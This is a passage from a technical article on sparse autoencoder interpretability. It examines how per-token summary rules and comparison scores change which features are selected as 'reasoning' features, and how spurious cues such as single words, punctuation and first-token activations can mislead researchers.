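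Method names can also make such comparisons confusing. One 2025 paper uses "token-level max pooling" to mean keeping the top features at each token and then summing them over the text. This is a form of summing, so a feature that is often among the top few could score highly without ever activating strongly.

### AxBench

A classifier that combines 128 features can work well even if none of them represents the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether a particular feature does. It uses 500 concepts taken from the automatically written labels of SAE features in two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that included it, and other texts without the concept served as negatives. To make detection harder, some of the test negatives used a related word in a different sense, such as a text about a savings bank when the concept was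 river banks. Wu and colleagues calculated each detection method's AUROC from the scores it gave the texts.

The methods score individual tokens, so the benchmark needs a rule for combining those scores. The researchers report inconsistently which rule they used, giving the maximum in the method description and the mean in the results section.

AxBench more likely scored each text by its maximum over tokens than by its mean, though the evidence is indirect. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the maximum when following AxBench's evaluation procedure for a later comparison. Wu and colleagues also used maxima when they let the SAE choose a feature with the help of labelled examples. In either case, the AxBench scores don't test the maximum against the mean, because Wu and colleagues applied the same rule to every method.

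Rumbelow's own method, exemplar partitioning, groups similar internal states into regions, each built around a state that occurred. A text's score for a region is the highest similarity between any of its tokens and the region's average state. These are the results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, together with AxBench's steering scores, which run from 0 to 2. Steering means changing the internal state to make the model write about the concept.

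| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature with the concept's original label | 0.755 | 0.151 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.911 | 0.132 |
| Word counts only | 0.931 | – |
| Exemplar partitioning | 0.937 | – |
| Linear probe | 0.946 | 0.091 |
| Difference between average states | 0.946 | 0.178 |

The first two rows have different scores only because they use different features. For the second row, Wu and colleagues computed every feature's maximum on 144 labelled texts and kept the feature with the highest AUROC. This raised the score by 15.6 points, about three times the average gap between the maximum and the mean in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. A researcher who wants a better detector may gain more by checking the feature than by changing the summary rule.

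Chance can't explain much of the improvement. If all 16,384 features were unrelated to the concept and independent of one another, the best would still reach an AUROC of roughly 0.69 on 144 texts. But the 0.911 was measured on separate test texts, where a feature that had done well only by chance would score about 0.5.

Exemplar partitioning improves on the chosen SAE feature by another 2.6 points. Both methods use the maximum for selection, and probably for scoring, so this is evidence about different ways of dividing up a model's internal states, not about the maximum itself. The concepts may also favour the maximum. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels lean towards concepts tied to particular tokens and miss more abstract ones.

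### Matching the rule to the text

The maximum is a reasonable first choice when a few words can reveal the property, as with hate speech, and the texts are fairly short. It also works better on features that are already specific than on the raw numbers of an internal state. The last token works better for properties that depend on how the parts of a text fit together, at least when the text is short enough for the model to carry the relevant information to the end. The maximum may therefore be a poor choice for detecting reasoning, because judging whether a passage contains a valid argument is more like judging whether an answer fits its question than like spotting an insult.

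The mean or the sum is usually better than the maximum for measuring how much of a text is about something. If there are enough labelled examples, it makes sense to learn the weights, as the attention probe does, instead of fixing a rule in advance.

Anthropic's study is a reason to test any of these choices on the kind of text where the detector will be used. The maximum looked like the better rule until the researchers tried it on human-written prompts, which came from a different source. This is only one dataset, but the researchers suggested that the maximum supplies more accidental clues, and that could affect any detector that takes maxima over thousands of features.

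### Good detectors with the wrong meaning

The AxBench result for word counts makes it harder to infer what a feature means from how well it detects a concept. This classifier uses only how often each word occurs in a text, with no access to the language model, yet it separated the texts better than the best SAE feature that Wu and colleagues could find. They attribute its success to statistical biases in text that language models write. A feature could therefore score above 0.9 on this benchmark by responding to vocabulary that tends to accompany the concept.

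The steering results give a second reason for doubt. The SAE features chosen with labelled texts were much better detectors than the features originally labelled with the concept, but slightly worse at making the model write about it. The linear probe was among the best detectors and was even worse at steering. If a feature were the model's own representation of a concept, we would expect it to do reasonably well at both detection and steering.

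Kantamneni and colleagues found several features that scored well as detectors by responding to something other than the intended concept. One separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. Another feature reached about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, and the researchers concluded that it was detecting text length.

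These features use the last token instead of the maximum, and they have the same problem. Any summary rule can turn an accidental difference between two collections into a high score.

A feature with a sensible label can still be narrower than its score suggests. A feature for living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond at all to the French phrase for "living room".

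## How can the choice of summary change which concept a feature is credited with?

In contrastive selection, researchers name features after the property that separates two collections of texts. They compare one summary value per text, so changing the summary rule can change which feature ranks first or which property the same feature is matched to.

### From two collections of texts to a name

A search for reasoning features has six steps:

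1. Collect texts that contain reasoning and texts that don't.
2. Run the model and the SAE on every text, and record each feature's activation at every token.
3. Apply a summary rule to get one number per feature and text.
4. Compare the two groups of numbers for each feature, usually with Cohen's d.
5. Rank the features by d and keep the top ones.
6. Call them reasoning features.

With R for the reasoning texts and N for the others, the formula in step 4 is

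d = (ā_R − ā_N) / s, where s² = [(n_R − 1)s_R² + (n_N − 1)s_N²] / (n_R + n_N − 2)

Here ā is the average summary in a group, s_R and s_N are the standard deviations within the groups, and n_R and n_N are the numbers of texts. If the groups are the same size, s² is the average of the two variances.

The summary rule is applied at step 3, and no later step uses the activations on individual tokens. Before ranking, Ma and colleagues applied three filters, all based on the same per-text maxima: a d of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6, and a statistical test with a strict correction for the number of features.

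The filters rule out chance. With 1,000 texts per group, a feature unrelated to reasoning would have a d within about 0.045 of zero most of the time, and the largest d among 16,384 such features would be only about 0.18. The top features therefore respond to some real difference between the collections, which may or may not be reasoning.

Other researchers carry out step 3 differently. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a model's answer before ranking the features. Jiang and colleagues use their yes-or-no version of the maximum and rank features by how much more often they appear in one collection than in another. Their features already have labels, so the ranking determines which labels describe the difference between the collections.

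### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a researcher compares two features on reasoning texts and other texts, all 64 tokens long. Feature A has an activation of 8 on the word "wait" and zero on everything else. The word occurs once in 50% of the reasoning texts and once in 5% of the others. Feature B is active on every token. Its activations are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 5.3 in reasoning texts and 5.0 in other texts, and a standard deviation of 1 in both.

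For feature A, the maximum is 8 if the text contains "wait" and 0 if it doesn't:

- The group averages are 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 and 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, a difference of 3.6.
- The variances are 64 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 16 and 64 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 3.04, so the pooled standard deviation is √(19.04 / 2) = 3.09.
- Cohen's d is 3.6 / 3.09 = 1.17.

Under the mean, every summary is 64 times smaller, which leaves d at 1.17.

For feature B, the two rules give very different results:

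- The highest of 64 independent normal values is on average about 2.34 standard deviations above their mean. The average maxima are therefore 7.64 and 7.34. A text's maximum has a standard deviation of about 0.452, so d = 0.3 / 0.452 = 0.66.
- The mean of 64 values has a standard deviation of 1 / √64 = 0.125, so d = 0.3 / 0.125 = 2.4.

A ranks first under the maximum, but B does under the mean. The AUROC ranking also reverses, because A scores 0.725 under both rules (counting ties as half), while B scores about 0.69 under the maximum and 0.96 under the mean.

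The difference could easily determine whether B becomes a candidate. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, the top 100 features had an average d between 0.675 and 1.043, depending on the model, layer and reasoning collection. A d of 0.66 is below all of these averages, and 2.4 is far above them.

B scores high under the mean because averaging combines weak evidence from many tokens. On a single token, its d is only 0.3, and its average activation is 6% higher in reasoning texts. Averaging 64 independent tokens multiplies the single-token d by √64 = 8. With 640-token texts, the same feature would have a d of about 7.6.

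A sparse feature can produce the same reversal, and it is more typical of SAE features than B, since most are inactive on most tokens. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports that an average of about 22 features out of 16,384 were active at the last token of a sentence in one middle layer of Gemma 3 27B. Suppose a sparse feature has an activation of 1 on a random 10% of tokens in reasoning texts and 5% of tokens in other texts. Nearly every text of either kind has at least one active token, so d is only 0.27 under the maximum, too low to pass Ma and colleagues' filter. Under the mean, d is 1.53, and the feature ranks above A.

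### Correlated tokens can undo the reversal

The calculation for B assumes that its activations within a text are independent, which is unlikely for real text. A formal passage tends to stay formal, so a feature that responds to formality would be high throughout some texts and low throughout others.

If every pair of tokens in a text has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean over n tokens is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

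With σ = 1, n = 64 and ρ = 0.1, this is 7.3 / 64 = 0.114. The standard deviation rises from 0.125 to 0.338, and B's d under the mean falls from 2.4 to 0.89. Feature A now ranks first under both rules:

| Summary rule | A | B, independent tokens | B, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.17 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Mean or sum | 1.17 | 2.40 | 0.89 |
| Last-token value | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

(The last-token row assumes that "wait" is equally likely to be at any position.)

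A correlation of only about 0.05 is enough to bring B level with A under the mean. With a correlation of 0.1, B's d under the mean can't exceed 0.3 / √0.1 = 0.95, however many tokens the researcher averages. The same correlation lowers the sparse feature's d from 1.53 to 0.56.

Whether two real features change places depends on how their activations are spread over tokens and how strongly those activations vary together within a text. A researcher can measure both from the activations recorded in step 2.

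### One feature, two names

The summary rule can also change which of two properties best matches a single feature. Suppose feature C, like A, has an activation of 8 on "wait", but also activates weakly on all other tokens. These weak activations average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4 in most texts, and 1.1 in texts about mathematics.

A researcher tests C in two comparisons. The first uses reasoning texts and other texts on the same subjects, with "wait" in 50% and 5% of them as before. The second uses mathematical and non-mathematical reference articles, none of which contain "wait". With independent tokens, the results are:

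| Comparison | d under the maximum | d under the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and other texts | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Mathematical and other articles | 0.55 | 2.00 |

C looks more like a reasoning feature under the maximum and more like a mathematics feature under the mean. Neither name fully describes C, because it responds strongly to one word and weakly to a subject.

This reversal persists under correlation, unlike the result for A and B. At a correlation of 0.1, C's d under the mean is about 0.35 for reasoning and 0.74 for mathematics, while the maximum still favours reasoning by a wide margin. Correlation makes the average background level less reliable, which weakens both comparisons under the mean.

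C's background also shows why the maximum can be better for finding a cue. Without the weak activations, "wait" would give a d of 1.17 under either rule. The weak activations leave d almost unchanged under the maximum but lower it by about a third under the mean.

### What each rule rewards

The maximum favours cues that are rare in ordinary text and much more common in the texts of interest. Boureau and colleagues worked this out for features that are either on or off at each position. Suppose that a feature is on with probability α₁ in one class and α₂ in the other, independently at each of P positions. They measure how well the classes separate by dividing the difference between the two averages by the sum of the two standard deviations. For the mean, this gives

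|α₁ − α₂| × √P / [√(α₁(1 − α₁)) + √(α₂(1 − α₂))]

With the maximum, each α becomes 1 − (1 − α)ᴾ, the chance that a text has at least one active position, and the factor √P disappears.

Two of their examples show how much the comparison between the maximum and the mean depends on the ratio of the probabilities. With 64 positions, a feature that is on 1% of the time in one class and 0.01% in the other scores 0.81 under the maximum and 0.72 under the mean. If the second probability is 0.5%, the mean is slightly better, with 0.24 against 0.21. The maximum scores higher in the first case because some texts contain the cue more than once, and the repeats add variation to the mean but don't affect the maximum.

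Feature A would have the same d if its activation on "wait" were 2 instead of 8, because d is measured in standard deviations. But the strength of a cue matters when a feature has other activations that the peak must exceed, as C does.

The mean favours small differences that run through a whole text, and these often come from its topic or style. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses averages to rank features, and its rankings include some that it associates with register, the style of language suited to a particular setting. One of these, in a Qwen model, is labelled "philosophy-of-mind". One would expect this from averaging, but the paper would need a second ranking based on maxima to show that averaging was the reason.

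A high mean can also come from a few strong tokens. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) points out that averaging can't distinguish a component that is steadily active at a moderate level from one with an occasional large spike. This is why A scores as well under the mean as under the maximum. Switching to the mean doesn't remove features that respond to a single word.

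The sum gives the same d as the mean if all texts are equally long, but otherwise it tends to be larger for longer texts. Suppose a feature like B averages 5.0 in both collections, but the reasoning texts have 100 tokens and the others 64. The average sums are then 500 and 320. If the tokens are independent, the sum gives a d of about 20, even though the feature responds identically to both kinds of text. The mean gives a d of zero, and the maximum gives about 0.37.

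The sum also increases when a word that activates the feature is repeated. If "so" occurs three times in every reasoning text and once in every other text, a feature that responds equally to each "so" will have a higher summed activation on the reasoning texts, but the same maximum activation on both.

None of these scores would show that A or B represents reasoning. The word "wait" fully explains A's result, although in real models a peak on that word may also depend on what comes before it. B's result could reflect reasoning, but it could also reflect formal style, mathematical vocabulary or longer sentences.

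### The comparison score matters too

The effect of a summary rule depends on what the researcher does with the summaries in step 4. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes two alternatives to Cohen's d. One is the plain difference between the group averages. The other, SDCV, divides the size of this difference by the sum of the two variances:

SDCV = |ā_R − ā_N| / (s_R² + s_N²)

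Applied to the original versions of A and B, with independent tokens, the three scores give:

| Score | A, maximum | B, maximum | A, mean | B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 1.17 | 0.66 | 1.17 | 2.40 |
| Difference in averages | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| SDCV | 0.19 | 0.73 | 12.1 | 9.6 |

The plain difference and Cohen's d both rank A first under the maximum and B first under the mean. SDCV reverses both rankings.

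This happens because SDCV depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling all of a feature's activations doubles the difference but quadruples the variances, so the score halves. Averaging makes A's summaries 64 times smaller, so its SDCV becomes 64 times larger. The plain difference has the opposite weakness, because it favours features with large activations. Cohen's d doesn't change with scale, which is a good reason to prefer it when features have very different typical activations.

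Scores based on how often a feature is active would miss B entirely. Ma and colleagues tried one of these, a frequency ratio:

(share of reasoning texts above a threshold + 0.01) / (share of other texts above it + 0.01)

Feature A's ratio is 0.51 / 0.06 = 8.5. Feature B's maximum is far above the threshold in every text, so its ratio is 1, the same as for a feature with no connection to reasoning. Jiang and colleagues' difference in document frequency, which is 45 percentage points for A and zero for B, has the same limitation.

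### How far do the selected sets overlap?

No published study appears to have repeated feature selection under several summary rules and reported how many of the selected features were the same. How often real features behave like A and B is therefore unknown.

Ma and colleagues made the most similar comparison, but they varied the score in step 4 instead of the summary rule in step 3. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they selected the top 100 features by each of three scores (Cohen's d, AUROC and the frequency ratio). They found substantial overlap between each pair of sets, measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one).

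This is evidence that their results don't depend on the choice among these scores, but all three scores start from the maximum. A feature that can't be detected from its maximum, such as the sparse one with a d of 0.27, would be missing from all three lists. The filters also contribute to the agreement, because every list is drawn from the features that pass them. For Gemma 2 9B, the results on mathematics problems cover only 78 features, presumably because no others passed, so any score would have selected the same 78.

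Changing the texts had a much larger effect. Ma and colleagues used two reasoning collections, one of hard mathematics problems with detailed solutions and one of questions and answers from many fields. Across six combinations of model and layer, the top-100 lists from the two collections shared 11 to 32 features, a Jaccard similarity of 0.058 to 0.190. Two random lists would share fewer than one feature on average. Even so, at least two thirds of the "reasoning features" from one collection were missing from the other's list. Different kinds of reasoning in the two collections may explain some of this, but differences in subject and vocabulary would have the same effect.

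Three other studies compared summary rules without comparing which features each rule selected. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how SAE features changed when a prompt included a reminder not to assume a correlation. Because the reminder made the prompts longer, the researchers repeated their analysis with the mean instead of the sum. Their conclusions were consistent but concerned groups of features, so individual features could have changed places within a group.

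*Follow the Features* used SAE features to choose 100 training examples for a language model. Using each feature's mean activation over tokens instead of its activation at the last token lowered the trained model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, by 0.28 percentage points to 1.96%. Choosing examples at random gave 1.45%. The choice of summary seems to have made some difference, but the small gap in scores doesn't show how much the two sets of examples overlapped, because very different sets could produce similar scores.

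Karne measured how much the active features overlapped when the same sentence appeared in different languages, scripts and wordings. Only using the last token clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Taking the mean over tokens gave erratic results across layers, and taking the maximum gave an overlap close to 1.0.

These results probably come from summarising the model's internal states and then applying the SAE, not from summarising SAE features. Karne counted a feature as active if its value was above zero, so the mean and the maximum of SAE activations should have given identical sets of active features, but the results differed.

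The missing comparison would take little work for anyone who has already recorded the activations on every token, because only steps 3 to 5 need repeating. It would also need a baseline, since two top-100 lists can differ just because the texts are a limited sample. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* shows one way to get this baseline, by resampling its texts 500 times and counting how often each feature stayed in the top 50. If switching from the maximum to the mean replaced many more features than resampling did, the difference would be due to the summary rule.

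## What can make a feature peak on a single token?

A feature may peak on a token because of the word there, because the model has gathered information from earlier text at that position, or because of the position itself, such as the start of the text. The location of the peak alone doesn't show which of these caused it.

### Identical peaks with different causes

Suppose that features D and E both have an activation of 5 on the full stop that ends a one-sentence restaurant review, and zero on every other token. D responds to full stops. E responds to complaints, but becomes active only when the sentence is over. Two more reviews tell them apart:

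| Text | Maximum of D | Maximum of E |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | 5 | 5 |
| The soup was hot and the waiter was kind. | 5 | 0 |
| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude! | 0 | 5 |

A researcher who had only the first review could not distinguish D from E, even with the activations on every token. The second review changes the content but keeps the full stop, and the third keeps the content but changes the full stop. Inserting the words that most strongly activate a feature into unrelated text likewise keeps the words but changes their context.

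Some features peak only on a particular token in a particular context. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes two features in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. One is active on full stops and newlines in technical text, the other on full stops in baking recipes. Both seem to make the model more likely to start a new idea, but the first favours words like "Additionally" and the second words like "Then". The label "full stops" would describe where both features peak but not how they differ. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several SAE features with similar labels, such as "sentence-ending full stops". Those labels may be complete, or they may omit a context that the feature also requires.

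### Context gathered at punctuation

A full stop has little meaning of its own, but it comes after the whole sentence, so attention can copy information about the sentence into the model's state at that token. Researchers have changed the states at punctuation marks to test whether models use this information.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes experiments on short stories about what characters like and dislike. Changing the model's states at full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrase that expressed the preference. When ten irrelevant tokens followed the phrase, the ratio rose to 0.63. The model therefore seems to rely more on the summary stored at full stops as the phrase gets further away.

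*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model could still answer questions with the states at most tokens set to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high as long as full stops and question marks kept their states, and collapsed when only those marks' states were set to zero. Other models relied on punctuation less consistently. In Gemma, the marks were sufficient in three layers (12, 15 and 17), but they were not both sufficient and necessary in any layer.

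These experiments concern the model's whole state, not SAE features, but they show that a feature that peaks on a full stop could be responding to almost anything in the preceding sentence.

The information a feature represents can also persist after its activation peaks. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how strongly the model's state pointed along a feature's direction in the tokens after the feature had been active. The signal faded gradually, and more slowly in real documents than in text stitched together from unrelated sentences. An ordinary SAE may show only part of this persistence, because the sparsity penalty applies to a feature's activation at every token. Training therefore discourages a feature from staying active throughout a passage, even if the property it represents is true of the whole passage.

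### The first token

In many language models, a few tokens have internal states in which some values are several orders of magnitude larger than usual. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these "massive activations" to one or two early blocks of the model and finds that these activations make the states at those tokens nearly constant. These tokens often receive a large share of the model's attention, regardless of their meaning.

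The first token is usually one of the tokens with extreme activations. In the example sentences "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports extreme values mainly at "Summer" and at the first full stop. Nothing about the word "Summer" explains this. The special marker that many models add at the start of every text isn't the whole explanation either, because *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that models without one also direct excess attention to the first position.

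SAEs can learn features for this position. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B with the start marker included and found 62 features that were active almost only on that marker. When they retrained from a different random starting point, only 3% of these features reappeared. Any concept a researcher assigned to one of them would almost certainly be wrong.

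Common SAE collections leave the start marker out of training. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's collection for its Gemma 2 models, excludes start, end and padding tokens, and *Llama Scope* (2024) excludes start and end markers. Delisle and Tan list the same exclusions for Gemma Scope 2, the collection that Ma and colleagues used for Gemma 3.

This doesn't fully solve the problem, for two reasons:

- Extreme states also occur elsewhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the states, and for 3% once Delisle and Tan left out the first position. Without the start marker, the same exclusion left 91%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it left 99.7% even with the default settings.
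- An SAE that never saw such states in training can behave badly on them. Delisle and Tan trained one for GPT-2 without the most extreme states. It worked as well as a standard SAE on ordinary tokens, but over all tokens its error was 3.5 times the total variance, against 0.004 times for the standard SAE.

Researchers therefore need to leave these tokens out when they take the maximum, as well as during training. The state at the start marker is the same in every text, because no earlier token can influence it. If a feature has an activation of 10 there and never exceeds 8 elsewhere, its maximum is 10 in every text, and Cohen's d can't reveal any difference between two collections. The start marker can hide a feature from contrastive selection in this way, but it can't create a false candidate if every text begins with it. An extreme state at the first full stop could create a false candidate,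 because 64-token passages of prose are more likely to contain a full stop than passages of computer code or tables.

Some features respond to position more gradually. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features that track how far a token is from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. If a feature's activation rises steadily from the start of the text, its maximum is at the last token and mostly measures the text's length.

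### How common are single-word features?

The simplest cause of a peak is the word itself. A single-token feature fires on one vocabulary item and its variants and almost nothing else. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million SAE features in five models and found that single-token features were concentrated in the first layer and much rarer in larger models. A follow-up by Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, covers 3.9 million features in six models.

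Cho and colleagues took the 20 tokens with the highest activations for each feature and required three things:

- The highest activation v₁ is well above the second highest, v₂, with (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ at least 0.3.
- One word and its variants fill at least 60% of the 20 places.
- The word is complete, not a fragment.

One feature that passed had "follow" as its word, along with "Follow", "follows", "followed" and "following".

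In GPT-2 Small, 364 of the 294,912 features (0.12%) met all three conditions. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides the count for all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. Allowing word fragments raises the count to 4,227 (1.4%), and the paper's loosest thresholds give 12,847 (4.4%).

Both studies report that single-token features are about 46 times as common in Gemma Scope as in Llama Scope. Part of this gap probably comes from the measurement. Cho and colleagues explain that a conversion step in Llama Scope changes the distribution of activations, so a test based on activations finds almost nothing there. Their second test compares each feature's direction with the model's own vectors for words. It found 2,872 features (0.27%) in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,626 (0.62%) in Gemma 2 2B. However, this test accepts only features above the 99th percentile of their layer on one of its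 measures, so it can't select more than about 1% of a layer. It is useful for choosing features to experiment on, but it can't show how common single-token features are.

Most of the disputed reasoning features are probably not strict single-token features. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of strict single-token features are in the first layer, whereas Ma and colleagues searched middle and late layers. A feature that responds to "wait", "but" and "let" would also not count as a strict single-token feature, because it responds to more than one token, even if it had nothing to do with reasoning.

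### Does removing the feature remove the word?

To test whether a model relies on these features, Cho and colleagues deleted them one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the model's state wherever the feature was active. They then measured the change in the logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) of the feature's word. For comparison, they deleted other features with similar activations.

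Deleting a single-token feature lowered the word's score significantly more than the comparison deletions did in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model and SAE. Most of the effects were small. For ordinary nouns, which made up about half the features, the score fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6%. Numbers had the largest average fall, 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%.

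The test is also narrow. At each position, a language model scores candidates for the next token. If a feature fires on "Manhattan", the experiment therefore measures how likely the model is to produce "Manhattan" again immediately afterwards. It doesn't test whether the model retains the information that the text mentioned Manhattan.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether other features made up for the deletion. They read the model's state at the same layer as if it were the final one, and counted how often the word's rank stayed within twice its previous value:

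| Model | SAE family | Share of features whose word kept its rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (first layer only) | res-jb | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 96% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the effect of deleting a feature depends on the SAE family. The contrast with Llama Scope is weak evidence for this, because they tested Llama Scope only on Llama-type models and the other families only on different models. They tested two families on each of two Gemma models, which allows a fairer comparison. The families differ by 23 points on one model and by only 3 on the other. They also matched 627 pairs of features by word in these models. Deleting the BatchTopK feature disrupted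 later layers more than deleting the Gemma Scope feature for the same word.

The SAE family seems to matter, though it is unclear how much. Even if a researcher is certain that a word causes a feature's peak, the peak doesn't show how much the model depends on that feature.

### Why common words capture features

An earlier paper, *Tokenized SAEs*, attributes these features to an imbalance in the training data. A model's state at a token closely resembles the state it would have if that token were the whole text, even in later layers. Common words and short phrases can appear in training a million or more times as often as any particular longer context. An SAE can therefore reduce its total error considerably by giving common words their own features.

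The proposed remedy is a lookup table with one vector T for every word in the vocabulary. The SAE adds the current word's vector when it rebuilds the state:

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ + T(current token)

With the lookup table, the features no longer have to represent the word's identity, which anyone can read from the text. In a blind comparison, the researchers scored 20 features per SAE for complexity, from 1 for single words to 5 for deep meaning. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another, though the samples are small. The lookup table doesn't change how the SAE computes its activations, so a feature can still peak because of a word.

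At first sight, Cho and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, only 5.7% of single-token features are for the 1,000 most common tokens, and 66.5% are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. But the second group contains nine times as many tokens. With 331 features in that layer and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the rates are:

| Frequency rank | Share of features | Features per 1,000 tokens |
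|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 5.7% | 19 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 66.5% | 24 |
| Above 10,000 | 27.8% | 2 |

Both groups of more common tokens have roughly ten times the rate of rare tokens, as expected from the imbalance. The complete-word rule exaggerates the difference because many rare tokens are word fragments.

SAEs also learn much besides word identity. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that about 24% of features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small don't respond to any short phrase on its own.

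### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent "wait" better than the reasoning around it. They model the state in a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets the overall strength of this variation.

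They give the SAE ideal conditions, with exactly one feature for each of the k directions, all at right angles. The activations z then minimise the rebuilding error plus a sparsity penalty:

‖h − Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Because the directions are at right angles, each activation can be solved for separately. The penalty moves every value towards zero by λ/2, and any value smaller than that becomes exactly zero. The cue's activation becomes a − λ/2. The varying part's total strength doesn't depend on k, but each of its directions has a typical value of only b/√(k − 1), which may be below the λ/2 cut-off.

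The theorem states that the share of the varying part's energy (its squared length) that survives is at most

√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Take λ = 0.4b and 100 varying directions. The cut-off is 0.2b, each direction has a typical value of 0.1b, and u = 2. The bound is then 5.4%. A cue with a = b keeps an activation of 0.8b, which is 64% of its energy. The bound is also generous, as an exact calculation shows:

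| Varying directions | u | Upper bound | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

In this model, contrastive selection would easily find the cue's feature, which is equally active in every reasoning state. With 100 varying directions, each of the other features would be active in only about 5% of those states.

The size of the effect depends on the type of SAE. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which sets small values to zero but doesn't shrink larger ones. With the same cut-off of 0.2b, the cue would keep all its energy, and the varying part would keep 26% with 100 directions and 0.1% with 400. Ma and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for SAEs that keep only the K largest values. With K = 5 and 100 directions, that bound allows up to 63% of the varying part to survive.

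Part of the conclusion is built into the set-up. The cue has a direction of its own, the same in every reasoning text, while reasoning has no shared direction at all, because g averages to zero. Suppose instead that all reasoning had something in common, and that the model represented it along one further direction r with strength b:

h = a·v₁ + b·r + b·g

The SAE would then keep 64% of the energy along r, the same as for the cue, and would have a feature for r that tracked reasoning. The theorem shows that sparsity favours whatever is stable and concentrated in one direction, but it can't show that cue words fit this description and reasoning doesn't.

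The theorem also assumes that each state spreads its variation thinly over all k − 1 directions. If each state instead used only one direction at full strength, with one direction for proof by contradiction and another for checking a calculation, for example, that direction would also keep 64% of its energy. The SAE would then have features for particular kinds of reasoning, but none for reasoning in general.

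Ma and colleagues call the model intentionally simplified and use it to motivate their experiments. They don't treat cues and reasoning as opposites, since words like "wait" can be a real part of how a language model reasons.

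## Does a feature fire when its strongest words are moved into unrelated text?

It often does. In their 14 main experiments, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each candidate reasoning feature's strongest words into text that contained no reasoning, and 45% to 90% of the features became more active. This is good evidence that those features can fire without reasoning, but it doesn't show that they respond only to words.

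### The injection test

The main experiments cover the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, each at layers 17, 22 and 27, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at layer 19. The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model R1. For each of these seven combinations of model and layer, Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from both s1K (hard problems) and General Inquiry (questions from many fields), and ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The candidates are the 100 features whose maximum activations in 64-token passages gave the highest Cohen's d.

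For every candidate, they looked up the tokens with the highest average activation, leaving out any that occurred fewer than five times. They then compared 500 unchanged passages without reasoning with 500 that had some of these tokens inserted. They tried eight ways of doing this. Four of them use three tokens from the feature's top ten:

- at the start of the passage
- scattered through it
- in place of existing tokens
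- as a list separated by commas

The other four insert sequences of two or three tokens that tend to activate the feature, so the words keep some of their usual neighbours. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token passage.

Cohen's d again measures the difference, this time between passages with and without the inserted words. The method with the largest d determines the feature's class:

| Largest d | Class | Chance that a passage with inserted words scores higher |
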